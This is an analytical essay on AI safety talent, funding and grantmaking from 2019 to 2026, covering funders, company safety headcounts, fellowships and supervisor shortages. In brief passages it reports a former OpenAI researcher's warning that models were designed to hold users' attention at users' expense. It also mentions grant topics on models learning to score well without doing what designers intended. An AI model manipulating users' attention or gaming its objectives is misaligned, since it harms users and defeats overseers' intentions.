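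McAleese said that whether the field was short of talent or funding depended on how good a researcher had to be to count as talented. He suspected that leadership was scarcer than either. SERI MATS had accepted about 60 of the 460 people who applied for its summer 2023 programme, which cost less than $1 million. He reasoned that the intake was small because few people could act as mentors or set up a similar programme, not because money or applicants were lacking.

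### The case for more organisations

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn argued that the field needed many more organisations, because existing ones were growing too slowly to employ the people who had trained for it. He had recently founded Apollo Research, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and he acknowledged that this biased him towards thinking there was room for new organisations.

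He based this mainly on the people he saw being rejected. He thought the applicants to Apollo's first hiring round alone could probably staff a handful of new organisations. Established groups, and the training programmes meant to prepare people for them, were turning away candidates with years of experience in machine learning. He guessed there were two to twenty times as many suitable people as places. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher figure was for those who would need up to six months and good mentoring.

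Hobbhahn admitted he had no solid method for this estimate. He could not publish details of his applicants, and several employers may have rejected the same person, which would make the surplus look larger than it was. But he was describing technical candidates for AI safety jobs, while the best-known rejected applicant of 2019 had mostly sought other kinds of work. Hobbhahn's account is therefore more relevant to whether research talent was scarce.

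He saw grants for independent research as a temporary solution for some of these people. People with families or established careers often could not accept the risk, and many worked better in a team. He thought AI safety employers had become used to hiring only people who could contribute immediately, while most industries expect to spend months training a new employee.

He blamed the slow growth partly on a shortage of people who could both direct research and build an organisation. Growth was also risky. Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment group, had planned to expand fairly quickly but had recently decided to shrink again. Many of the people best qualified to mentor beginners worked at large AI companies, where high salaries, strong colleagues and plenty of computing power gave them little reason to leave.

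Hobbhahn also thought the field was far too small. He assumed that 100 to 500 people were working on alignment full-time, and compared this with the 130,000 who worked on the Manhattan Project and the 400,000 on the Apollo programme. To reach that scale, the field would have to grow about a thousandfold. If transformative AI arrived around 2040, that would mean growing tenfold every five years or so. He expected it sooner and preferred tenfold growth every two years, which existing organisations probably could not manage.

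The comparison shows his ambition, but not how many people alignment needs. Those projects employed large numbers of people once scientists and engineers had a reasonable idea of what to build. A field still looking for promising approaches might gain much less from its hundred-thousandth worker.

He proposed a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for groups of up to five people to spend about a year doing research together. A group would cost at most $1.5 million. If the work went badly, the members could take the experience they had gained to another organisation.

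He answered the objection that good research agendas were scarcer than people by arguing that a new group could begin by reproducing or extending someone else's work. He made a similar argument about mentors, saying that every senior researcher was once a junior one and that people learn to supervise by doing it. He accepted that a few people might produce most of the valuable research, but said that nobody could reliably identify them in advance.

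These replies are persuasive for a modest number of experiments, but less so for tenfold growth every two years, because inexperienced leaders would then be supervising even less experienced staff throughout the field. Hobbhahn's claim that very little would be lost if a group failed also leaves out the time grantmakers would have to spend choosing groups and helping those that got into trouble.

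Ajeya Cotra, who was responsible for Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, replied that AI safety was a top priority there and that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on it, including on new organisations. But she said that someone who started one after reading Hobbhahn's essay would not necessarily find it easy to get money from her, because she was the only person there who worked mainly on technical research grants and had no team.

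She had begun making grants in November 2022 and had spent her first few months on applicants affected by FTX's collapse, mostly academics. Renewing existing grants then took up much of her time. She had avoided an open call for proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications. Grants to new organisations, especially those with young founders, were more complicated than academic grants, and Open Philanthropy had not yet worked out how to judge these organisations, so it held them to a higher standard.

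A reader was surprised that Open Philanthropy had so few technical grantmakers after giving more than $300 million for work on AI risk. The organization was already recruiting. In autumn 2023 it advertised more than 20 jobs across its work on catastrophic risks, and *New roles on my team* announced three more in technical AI safety.

Hobbhahn and Cotra agreed on more than it might seem. He saw capable people who lacked money and organisations, and she had money and wanted to spend more of it. The problem that separated them was deciding which groups to trust, and neither a larger endowment nor more applicants would have solved it.

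### Spending money to find rare talent

Another 2023 essay, about possible alignment "megaprojects", assumed that the field was short of talent but identified a different need for money. If only very rare people can make useful progress on alignment, the field has to search for and train them, and the programmes that do this may lack funding.

The essay compared alignment with twentieth-century physics and mathematics, when the American government spent heavily on finding and supporting exceptional people. Top basketball teams similarly look into almost anyone over seven feet tall. The essay suggested that a government could give alignment researchers a guaranteed income, build a town where they could live rent-free, or pay for a network of universities for the subject. More modest proposals included an office to check researchers' results and turn them into formal mathematics.

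Many of these ideas are far-fetched, and the essay gave no costs and no evidence that any would produce better researchers. It also conceded that several would achieve little unless someone paid for the whole project. Its argument about training is sounder, because a funder can pay to train teachers when a programme lacks them, though this shifts the shortage to people who can train teachers and takes longer to help.

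Hobbhahn wanted places for people who were already good enough to contribute, while the essay's proposal was to find people who might be much better than anyone already in the field. Funding more places would show results within a year or two, but the search for exceptional people might show nothing for a decade, which makes it much less attractive to a funder who expects advanced AI before then.

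### When one funder supplies most of the money

Open Philanthropy was not short of money in the way the Long-Term Future Fund was. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) records that Open Philanthropy planned to raise its total giving from $650 million to $700 million that year. The Long-Term Future Fund's gap of $640,000 a month comes to about $7.7 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of Open Philanthropy's planned giving. Open Philanthropy had said that a lack of opportunities, rather than its budget, had historically limited its spending on catastrophic risks.

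In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop supporting a few areas within its existing causes. These areas accounted for less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants, and it planned to keep increasing its spending elsewhere. An applicant could now convince the Open Philanthropy expert who assessed the proposal and still be ineligible because Good Ventures would not fund work in that area.

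Muehlhauser, who by then led Open Philanthropy's AI governance work, started a thread called *lukeprog's quick takes*. A commenter there argued that people reasonably treated Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as one funder. The commenter thought Good Ventures had very little interest in funding right-of-centre organisations. That could be a serious gap in AI policy, where some of the politicians a group needs to persuade will be on the right.

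Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy said that its spending on technical safety had risen too slowly. Peter Favaloro, who was building a second team there for technical grants, blamed a shortage of grantmakers over the previous year or two, caused by the difficulty of hiring them. But when Open Philanthropy's staff looked for opportunities they had missed, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. Some projects may have needed a grantmaker's help to become ready. People may have been reluctant to start others while their most likely funder had no open call.

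So one funder could spend too little on technical research while its main donor's withdrawals left other groups without money. By McAleese's figures for 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $73 million to AI safety and the other two surviving funds gave $12 million between them. If Open Philanthropy had dropped 5 per cent of that amount and increased the rest of its grants by 10 per cent, its total would have risen to about $76 million. But the groups it dropped would have needed $3.65 million from elsewhere, equal to 30 per cent of what the other two funds gave.

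If ten equally large funders had supplied the same $85 million and one had dropped 5 per cent of its grants, the others could have replaced the money by giving about 0.5 per cent more. The decision would then have been nearly harmless, although it is very damaging when funding is concentrated. Good Ventures' withdrawals covered several causes and did not cut safety grants by a uniform 5 per cent, so the calculation only illustrates the effect of concentration.

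These figures understate the problem because the smaller funds were not fully independent. Open Philanthropy provided two of every three dollars that the Long-Term Future Fund raised under the 2023 match. Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, was also the main donor behind Lightspeed Grants, a newer grantmaker that planned to give away $5 million in its first round. Four funders could therefore amount to two large donors and a number of small ones.

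Concentrated funding also makes a rejection harder to interpret. A project that ten funders with different views turn down is probably weak, but if one funder rejects it and the rest follow that funder's judgement or depend on its money, the later rejections add little information. EA Funds hoped that its independence would make grantees more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, which suggests that some were reluctant to do so.

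As a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, Mowshowitz struggled to find applications worth funding. When he returned for the 2024 round, he found more than twice as many applications, of consistently higher quality, and wanted to fund far more than the available money allowed.

The same person read the applications in both years, which makes the comparison more useful than most, though his opinions about AI and about what might help had also changed. The field had trained more people and started more organisations since 2021, which could explain the better applications. But the Future Fund had closed and Good Ventures had just stopped funding some kinds of work, so some applicants were existing groups looking for a new donor. The number of applications had therefore grown faster than the amount of research the field could do.

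## 2021 to 2026: frontier AI companies hire safety researchers

While small projects competed for grants of a few tens of thousands of dollars, some of the field's best-known researchers worked for frontier AI companies, which trained the most capable AI models and did not need donors. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left one of these companies, OpenAI, and in 2021 founded another, Anthropic, which they presented as more focused on safety.

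Jaan Tallinn, who also gave to safety charities, was an early investor in Anthropic. He led its $124 million investment round in May 2021, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). That is about three and a half times what the Long-Term Future Fund ever gave away. The investors bought shares, so they could hope to get their money back. Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022, when it had around 40 staff.

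### What the companies could offer

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It needs this computing power to develop new models and run its AI system, Claude, for customers. But one per cent of that sum, about $90 million, would be more than Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in all of 2022.

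Company researchers can also study a model during training and ask for changes. Outsiders usually get the finished model, and companies tell them little about its training methods or data.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that many researchers at frontier companies earn about $1 million a year and that a few earn more than $30 million. It puts a postdoctoral researcher's pay at about $50,000. These are rough figures for AI researchers in general, and the estimate for frontier companies relies on a website that collects data on pay at OpenAI. Less data is available on pay for safety jobs. OpenAI advertised a senior safety post at $555,000 and hired someone from Anthropic to fill it, according to *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026), a short summary of a Bloomberg report.

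The strongest of the Long-Term Future Fund's fictional grants pays $120,000 a year, which is a rough guide to pay outside the companies. The OpenAI post paid four to five times as much, and the typical company researcher described by Epoch AI earns about eight times as much. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the OpenAI job was senior and the grant was for someone working alone.

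Charities could once count on people who cared about the cause to accept lower pay, but they lose much of that advantage when a company offers both the cause and a higher salary. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI's leaders might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* describes a common belief among people who follow the field that Anthropic devotes more to making AI go well than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and that those two devote more than Meta or Elon Musk's xAI.

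### How many safety staff the companies have

The companies do not publish how many people they employ to work on safety. When they declined to tell Olson (2026) for her Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to work out the number from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The 373 were about 3.4 per cent of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

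Glass.ai used a wide definition that included people who align models with human values, keep systems secure, or try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also looked at staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none gave a better one. Anthropic argued that safety work is part of the job in all its key teams.

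*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) uses a narrower count and gives much lower numbers. It includes only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, and lists governance staff separately.

| Company | Technical safety, 2025 (narrow) | Governance, 2025 | Safety staff, 2026 (wide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | not listed | 119 |
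| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 | no separate figure |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 | about 200, from a weaker source |

The figure of about 200 for OpenAI comes from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous commentary on Olson's column that also mentions reports of two or three safety staff at xAI. Subtracting these and Anthropic's 119 from the total of 373 would leave about 50 for Google DeepMind. One commenter on the 2025 count gave a similar figure, believing that DeepMind's safety team had 40 or more people. However, Mentat's and Glass.ai's figures may be based on different definitions of safety staff.

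The 2025 figures are intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published research. Another commenter noticed that the count's estimates for earlier years had consistently been revised upward, and suggested that the current ones might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. The narrow count is still more relevant to research on catastrophic risks, though the true numbers are probably somewhat higher.

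The companies' share of technical safety staff depends heavily on the definition used. On the narrow count, the three companies employed 85 of the 604 people working on technical safety in 2025, or 14 per cent. Replacing the 85 with Glass.ai's 373 raises their share to 42 per cent, which is too high because only the companies' staff are counted under the wider definition.

The number of staff is also a poor guide to what they achieve. Olson mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen people did most of the protein-folding work that helped Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, win a Nobel Prize. The company had about 4,000 employees.

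### The Superalignment team

OpenAI made the most ambitious promise of resources for safety research. In 2023 it created a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised to use 20 per cent of its computing power for the research. That December it announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers, with support from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

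OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it. Sutskever left to start his own company, and Leike joined Anthropic. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) had left by August 2024. People outside OpenAI who had received the grants could continue their projects, but the team that might have run another round no longer existed.

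This weakens the case for researchers to join the companies for their computing power. A charity with a signed grant knows roughly what it can spend. The Superalignment team was promised much more, but it depended on managers who could change their priorities at any time.

### Where fellowship graduates go

Donors pay for many of the fellowships that prepare people for safety research, so it matters to them who employs the graduates. The best-known example is MATS, called SERI MATS when the Long-Term Future Fund supported it. MATS reports that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10 per cent founded organisations in the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the evidence on hiring, repeats these figures but says they probably don't apply to other fellowships, because MATS is prestigious and its graduates may find jobs more easily.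 Chris Clay's analysis of several programmes also suggested a figure of about 80 per cent, though Clay gave several reasons it might be unreliable.

The 80 per cent figure counts jobs at companies and charities together. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni where they worked, and 123 answered. That is about the size of one current cohort, although the survey covered more than eight cohorts. MATS warns that those who answered were mostly engaged and successful alumni, so the survey probably makes the programme look better than it is.

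In an earlier survey, three people who had completed MATS said they worked on AI capabilities. Two were at Anthropic helping with pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and one of them also worked on alignment. Three people are too few to prove a trend, but a donor who paid to train them had partly subsidised a company's recruitment.

### Do the companies enlarge the field or drain it?

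The simplest argument that company hiring enlarges the field is that the field outside the companies has grown too. According to the 2025 count, the estimated number of people in technical safety rose from about 300 in 2022 to 600. Even if all 85 researchers at the three companies had joined after 2022, about 215 of the extra people would have been working elsewhere. By 2025, 31 people worked at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and 19 worked at Apollo Research. Neither organization existed in 2022. Part of the rise, however, comes from the 2025 list including groups that the 2022 estimate left out.

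Safety research has still grown more slowly than the rest of AI. According to the 2025 count, the number of technical safety staff was growing by 21 per cent a year, while a commenter estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 per cent. The companies can therefore hire more safety researchers every year even as safety becomes a smaller share of their work.

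The number of staff would matter less if employees could change what their companies did. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a rebellion that was reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic also disclosed, in the prospectus for its public share sale, that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Months earlier, Olson had reported that former staff rarely saw companies hold back models for safety reasons. The delay shows that a company will sometimes accept a setback, but not that its safety researchers were the reason. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that competition makes it harder for companies to put safety first.

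The argument that companies take researchers from independent groups concerns senior people more than total numbers. Hobbhahn complained in 2023 that the companies employed many of the best potential mentors, and the 2026 review found that organisations struggled to find senior researchers who could supervise others. If a group of one experienced researcher and five beginners loses the experienced one to a company, it may lose most of the work of all six, even though the number of researchers in the field stays the same.

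It is plausible that hiring by AI companies has left safety charities short of senior researchers, but this is hard to demonstrate. A young field would have few senior people even if no company had hired any of them, and the best-documented moves are from one company to another, like the hire for OpenAI's $555,000 post. Demonstrating the effect would require following named researchers over several years and finding out who, if anyone, replaced them.

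The third view is that many people with safety jobs mainly help the companies sell products. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the jobs the companies advertised in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31 per cent of open posts at Anthropic, up from 17 per cent a year earlier, and 28 per cent at OpenAI, up from 18 per cent. Research of every kind made up 12 per cent at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. These figures count vacancies, not existing staff, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. They show where the companies are trying to grow, but little about what their safety teams do.

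AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for some safety work, whether or not their managers worry about catastrophe. Nearly half of the AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills, according to the 2026 review. Good security can stop criminals or foreign governments from stealing a dangerous model, and it also protects a company's most valuable property. Similarly, a chatbot that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell.

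Some former employees have described a conflict between the two aims. Zoe Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI in early 2026, warned that it was designing its models to hold users' attention at the expense of their welfare. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned that February and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. People who resign in protest are not typical employees, but Sharma's role let him observe any such pressure directly.

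Current evidence suggests that the field has grown despite company hiring, and perhaps partly because of it. It is reasonable to worry about the loss of senior people to companies, but nobody has measured it. How much of the companies' safety work mainly serves products depends on how one classifies that work, and only the companies have the information to classify it well.

### Governments, company grants and new research companies

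Governments have also hired AI safety staff since 2023. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks. In the 2025 count, the institute had 25 governance staff and 50 technical staff, more technical safety researchers than any of the three companies had by the same definition. The European AI Office had 50 governance staff, and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had 10. Together the three government bodies employed about 135 people, or 12 per cent of the whole field. Some government posts require a particular nationality, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy, which limits whom governments can hire.

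The British institute also pays for research elsewhere. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for outside researchers.

Companies also offer grants, though much smaller ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per grant for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Suggested projects include making safeguards that still work after someone retrains a model, and predicting when a model will learn to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The company pays in credits for Tinker, its own service for customising models. These might be very useful to a university researcher who has a salary but no computing budget, but they would not cover living expenses for the software engineer who had asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $50,000 to live on while retraining.

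A group of new research companies, sometimes called neolabs, have raised far more than any safety charity. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 such companies, founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product. One of the neolabs, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded in June 2024, has raised $8 billion. When Todd wrote his 2015 essay, Open Philanthropy expected it might eventually give that much to all its causes combined.

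Safe Superintelligence says its only product will be a safe AI system that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. It intends to make AI more capable while keeping safety ahead. People who think the company can do both might count its $8 billion as money for safety, while those who think it is adding another competitor to a dangerous race would count very little of it. Either way, a researcher cannot apply for the money to study a risk the company considers unimportant.

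The new companies have also had trouble keeping their staff. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* recounts that Murati brought about 20 people with her from OpenAI. One of her co-founders, Andrew Tulloch, had returned to Meta by October 2025. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left in January 2026, and Metz went to OpenAI. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, moved to Meta in June 2025. Billions of dollars created new employers quickly, but those employers competed for many of the same people.

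### What a donor's money buys when a company is the alternative

A donor who funds a researcher contributes only the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a charity can employ a researcher for $200,000 a year, and that she would produce 100 units of useful safety research there or 80 on a company's safety team.

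| What she would do without the grant | What the company does if she takes the grant | Gain in units | Cost per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the company's safety team | Leaves the post empty | 20 | $1 million |
| Join the company's safety team | Hires a newcomer who produces 70 | 90 | $222,000 |
| Work on the company's products | Makes no difference to safety | 100 | $200,000 |
| Find no work in the field | Is not involved | 100 | $200,000 |

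In the first case, most of the grant pays for research that the company would have funded anyway. If the charity also had to match a company salary of $1 million, the cost per 100 units would rise to $5 million. The second case is much better because the company has a fixed number of safety posts and hires someone new. So a donor needs to know whether companies fill a set number of posts or hire everyone who is good enough, and staff counts don't show which.

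The third row assumes that product work neither helps nor harms safety. A donor who thinks faster progress makes AI more dangerous would put the gain above 100. The fourth row describes the applicants rejected in earlier years. A charity that has someone to supervise them can hire them without bidding against a company.

The gain also depends on what the researcher would do differently outside the company. An employee may be unable to publish criticism of the company's models or advise a government on regulating it. If her independent work were worth 60 per cent more, 160 units instead of 100, the gain in the first row would quadruple from 20 to 80. Donors therefore have more reason to pay for research that companies would not do than for slightly better versions of what company teams already do.

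The same numbers apply when a company hires someone whom a donor already supports. The charity loses 100 units of work, the company's safety team gains 80, and the donor has $200,000 a year to spend on someone else. If the charity can hire the newcomer who produces 70, the total rises from 100 to 150, and the company pays for the growth. If nobody suitable is available, the total falls to 80 and the donor's money goes unspent. By 2026 a charity could often replace a junior researcher with one of the many fellowship graduates, but it had far fewer candidates to replace the person who supervised them.

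## 2025 to mid-2026: too few grantmakers and senior staff

The technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, made $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected to make over $140 million in 2025, according to *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025). The team's headcount had tripled in the year since Jake Mendel left theoretical research to join it. He and his colleagues thought the impact per dollar of their grants covered about the same range as before, which would mean they had roughly tripled the money going to excellent projects as well as to marginal ones.

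This suggests that the field had lacked people to assess projects, as Toon Alfrink argued in 2019, rather than good projects. If good projects had been scarce, a larger team would have had to fund worse ones.

Coefficient Giving's other AI safety programmes grew too. It committed $168 million across technical research, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

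### Were good projects plentiful?

A funder that decides to spend more will usually hire people to do it, so the decision could explain both the new staff and the new grants. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, described Good Ventures as eager to speed up its giving. But in 2023, *New roles on my team* had already said that giving to technical research was far below where it should be, with considerable room to grow. The money was available before the team expanded, which supports Mendel's account.

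A rise in the number of applicants is harder to rule out. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical research in 21 areas. Applicants had to write only 300 words at first, and *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* described the call as partly "an experiment to understand the demand" for funding. Ajeya Cotra had avoided an open call in 2023 because she could not have kept up with the applications. The new staff therefore made the call possible, and it brought in proposals the funder might not otherwise have seen. By then, training programmes had also produced more researchers who could apply.

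The claim about impact per dollar is the weakest part of the evidence. The people who chose the grants also judged them, in a post meant to attract job applicants, and most of the research was not yet finished. Coefficient Giving's general bar is a "social return" of 2,000, meaning that each grant dollar should do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone with an income of $50,000. But according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), people who assess AI safety grants mostly rely on heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. With methods this rough, a team might not notice if its grants became a fifth less useful.

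Mendel's best example began when Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and after several conversations gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, a start-up working on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. Both said they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. Theorem later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its start-up programme, though a donor can learn little from that about how much safer it will make AI.

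If grantmakers can enlarge projects in this way, the supply of good projects depends partly on how many grantmakers there are and what they know. One of Mendel's colleagues thought the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and alignment theory without Mendel, because the colleague knew those subjects less well.

A critic who had spoken to Coefficient Giving three times thought that most of its grantmakers still lacked a good technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment. The critic guessed that one more person with that understanding could roughly double the amount of really well-directed money. Many of the candidates the critic suggested did not want to leave research but were interested in regranting. If the critic is right, hiring more people who share the team's views would do little to help the proposals the team overlooks.

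### How many grantmakers the field has

In March 2026, Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were assessing and recommending AI safety grants. He had spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. He thought that counting programme leaders and advisers would raise it to between 70 and 90. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats the figure of 30 to 60.

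The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts 109 people who work on AI safety at the funders it covers, though many of its figures are best guesses. The largest funders include Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors; Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit; and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | AI safety staff | Expected 2026 giving per member of staff |
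|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 | $27 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 | $12.5 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 | $3.75 million |

The amount given away per member of staff varies more than thirtyfold, depending on the size of the grants and how closely staff examine them. In 2026, Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and began requiring only one person besides the investigator to approve a typical grant. It approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after their first conversation. Two of its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which had decided to shrink in 2023.

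The shortage of grantmakers therefore results partly from how much checking a funder requires. After making these changes, Coefficient Giving still named staff time as the main limit on its work, and 80,000 Hours heard similar complaints from other major funders. 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so it is not an independent source.

The fullest debate about this followed Luke Muehlhauser's recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He predicted that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

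A reader doubted that the field needed so many more grantmakers. Using rough estimates of 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, the reader calculated that there were 28 people per grantmaker. If an average organisation has 10 staff, each grantmaker has only about three organisations to assess. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number was how many people could work on AI safety if funded. Much of a grantmaker's job is also what funders call active grantmaking, which means finding a gap, finding someone to start an organisation that fills it, and helping them set it up. This takes far more time per dollar than reading applications. Muehlhauser's team had closed an open call for proposals to make time for it.

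Another reader pointed out that the argument for hiring more assessors changes if money is plentiful but strong applicants are few. The new assessors would then have little to assess, and the case for hiring them would depend on whether active grantmaking works. Muehlhauser reported strong success with it but gave no figures. Coefficient Giving could provide better evidence by comparing the organisations it helped to start with those that applied unprompted.

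The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes assessed applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked why money was going unspent when he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. They included MATS and two groups that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research. The fund's part-time assessors spend a month or two investigating and then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He did not see how their work could be worthwhile if Coefficient Giving needed so many more specialists.

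Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. It might want money from other donors, or its extra work might be useful but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. It might have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for someone to investigate its request. More grantmakers would help in the last two cases. They would not directly help a group that wants other donors, and a group whose extra work falls below the bar would need a lower bar or a better plan.

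### Why the funder could not fill its posts

Muehlhauser's team extended its application deadline because too few people had applied. An unsuccessful applicant later posted the rejection email, which mentioned more than 1,500 applications. To people who had read similar appeals since 2017, employers again seemed to be announcing a desperate shortage and then rejecting nearly everyone.

The two statements are compatible if very few of the 1,500 could do the job. When Mendel received his offer, he was the only candidate left. His team wanted people who could succeed as researchers and already knew the field, but most such people preferred to do research or had settled elsewhere. Some strong researchers who applied lacked other qualities the job required.

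Alexander had understood from Hazell that grantmakers needed at least six years' experience. Muehlhauser disagreed, naming four colleagues he had hired during or soon after their studies who went on to direct large sums. But he could take on only so many beginners before he needed more experienced managers for them, a problem that the research groups his organization funded also had.

Several readers asked why Coefficient Giving didn't hire slightly weaker candidates rather than leave millions of dollars unspent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong grantmaker would choose grants worth 100 units and the best available candidate would choose grants worth 80 with the same money. If a year's delay makes research worth 15 per cent less, a strong grantmaker hired next year would choose grants worth 85 units, and the funder should leave the post empty until then. If the delay makes research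 worth 40 per cent less, because advanced AI may arrive soon, those grants would be worth only 60 units, and the funder should hire the weaker candidate now.

This leaves out the manager's time, and counting it would favour waiting. It also assumes the funder will find the strong grantmaker next year, which the funder's record made doubtful. Coefficient Giving argues that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations can do more with money today than with money in two years. Both are reasons to accept weaker candidates. Mendel expected his team's hiring bar to fall slightly. He thought lowering it a lot would do diffuse, long-term harm, but acknowledged that the team might be getting the balance wrong.

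One reader suggested letting more people start by making very small grants or assessing grants part-time, then giving larger budgets to those who did well. This would cost little and test their judgement on real grants before anyone had to hire a full-time grantmaker.

### Thousands of fellows and too few supervisors

Most new researchers get their funding through fellowships, which pay them to study or do supervised research for a few months. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical fellowships in 2026. Its author, who had been in the field for four months, collected about three years of public evidence on hiring. She found in her own unpublished research that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. MATS admits 4 to 7 per cent, according to Berger.

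The 2025 count of AI safety staff put the whole field at about 1,100 people, so a single year's fellows would be about twice that number. If the field grew by 21 per cent a year, the rate that count gave for technical staff, it would add about 230 jobs in a year, or one for every nine to eleven fellows. The true ratio is probably better, because the count missed some people, departures also create vacancies, and some fellows attend more than one programme or already have a job. MATS reported that 80 per cent of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety, but those cohorts were smaller and came from one of the best-known programmes, so the figure is a poor guide to what will happen to 2,000 fellows in one year.

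Selection also depends partly on luck, because some fellowships receive thousands of applications per cohort and can spend little time on each, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. Many programmes nevertheless take fewer people than they have room for. The review suggests that they could at least send promising rejected candidates straight to another programme's interviews.

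John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers to find out why employers did not take more beginners. He concluded that organisations were extremely selective because they had too few experienced researchers and could only take people who needed little supervision. This selectiveness leaves juniors without work.

Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, each able to supervise three juniors for three years. It has 300 junior places, and 100 juniors finish each year. A quarter of them, 25 people, become supervisors, and the rest work independently. The next year, the field has 175 open places, 100 left by the juniors who finished and 75 under the new supervisors. If 400 people finish fellowships that year, 225 of them won't find a place, however good they are.

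If AI companies hire away 15 supervisors each year, the field gains 10 a year instead of 25. It then adds 30 junior places instead of 75, which leaves 270 fellows without one. The shortage also grows, because training fewer juniors means having fewer supervisors three years later. If a donor responds by paying for 100 more fellowships, another 100 fellows will be left without a place.

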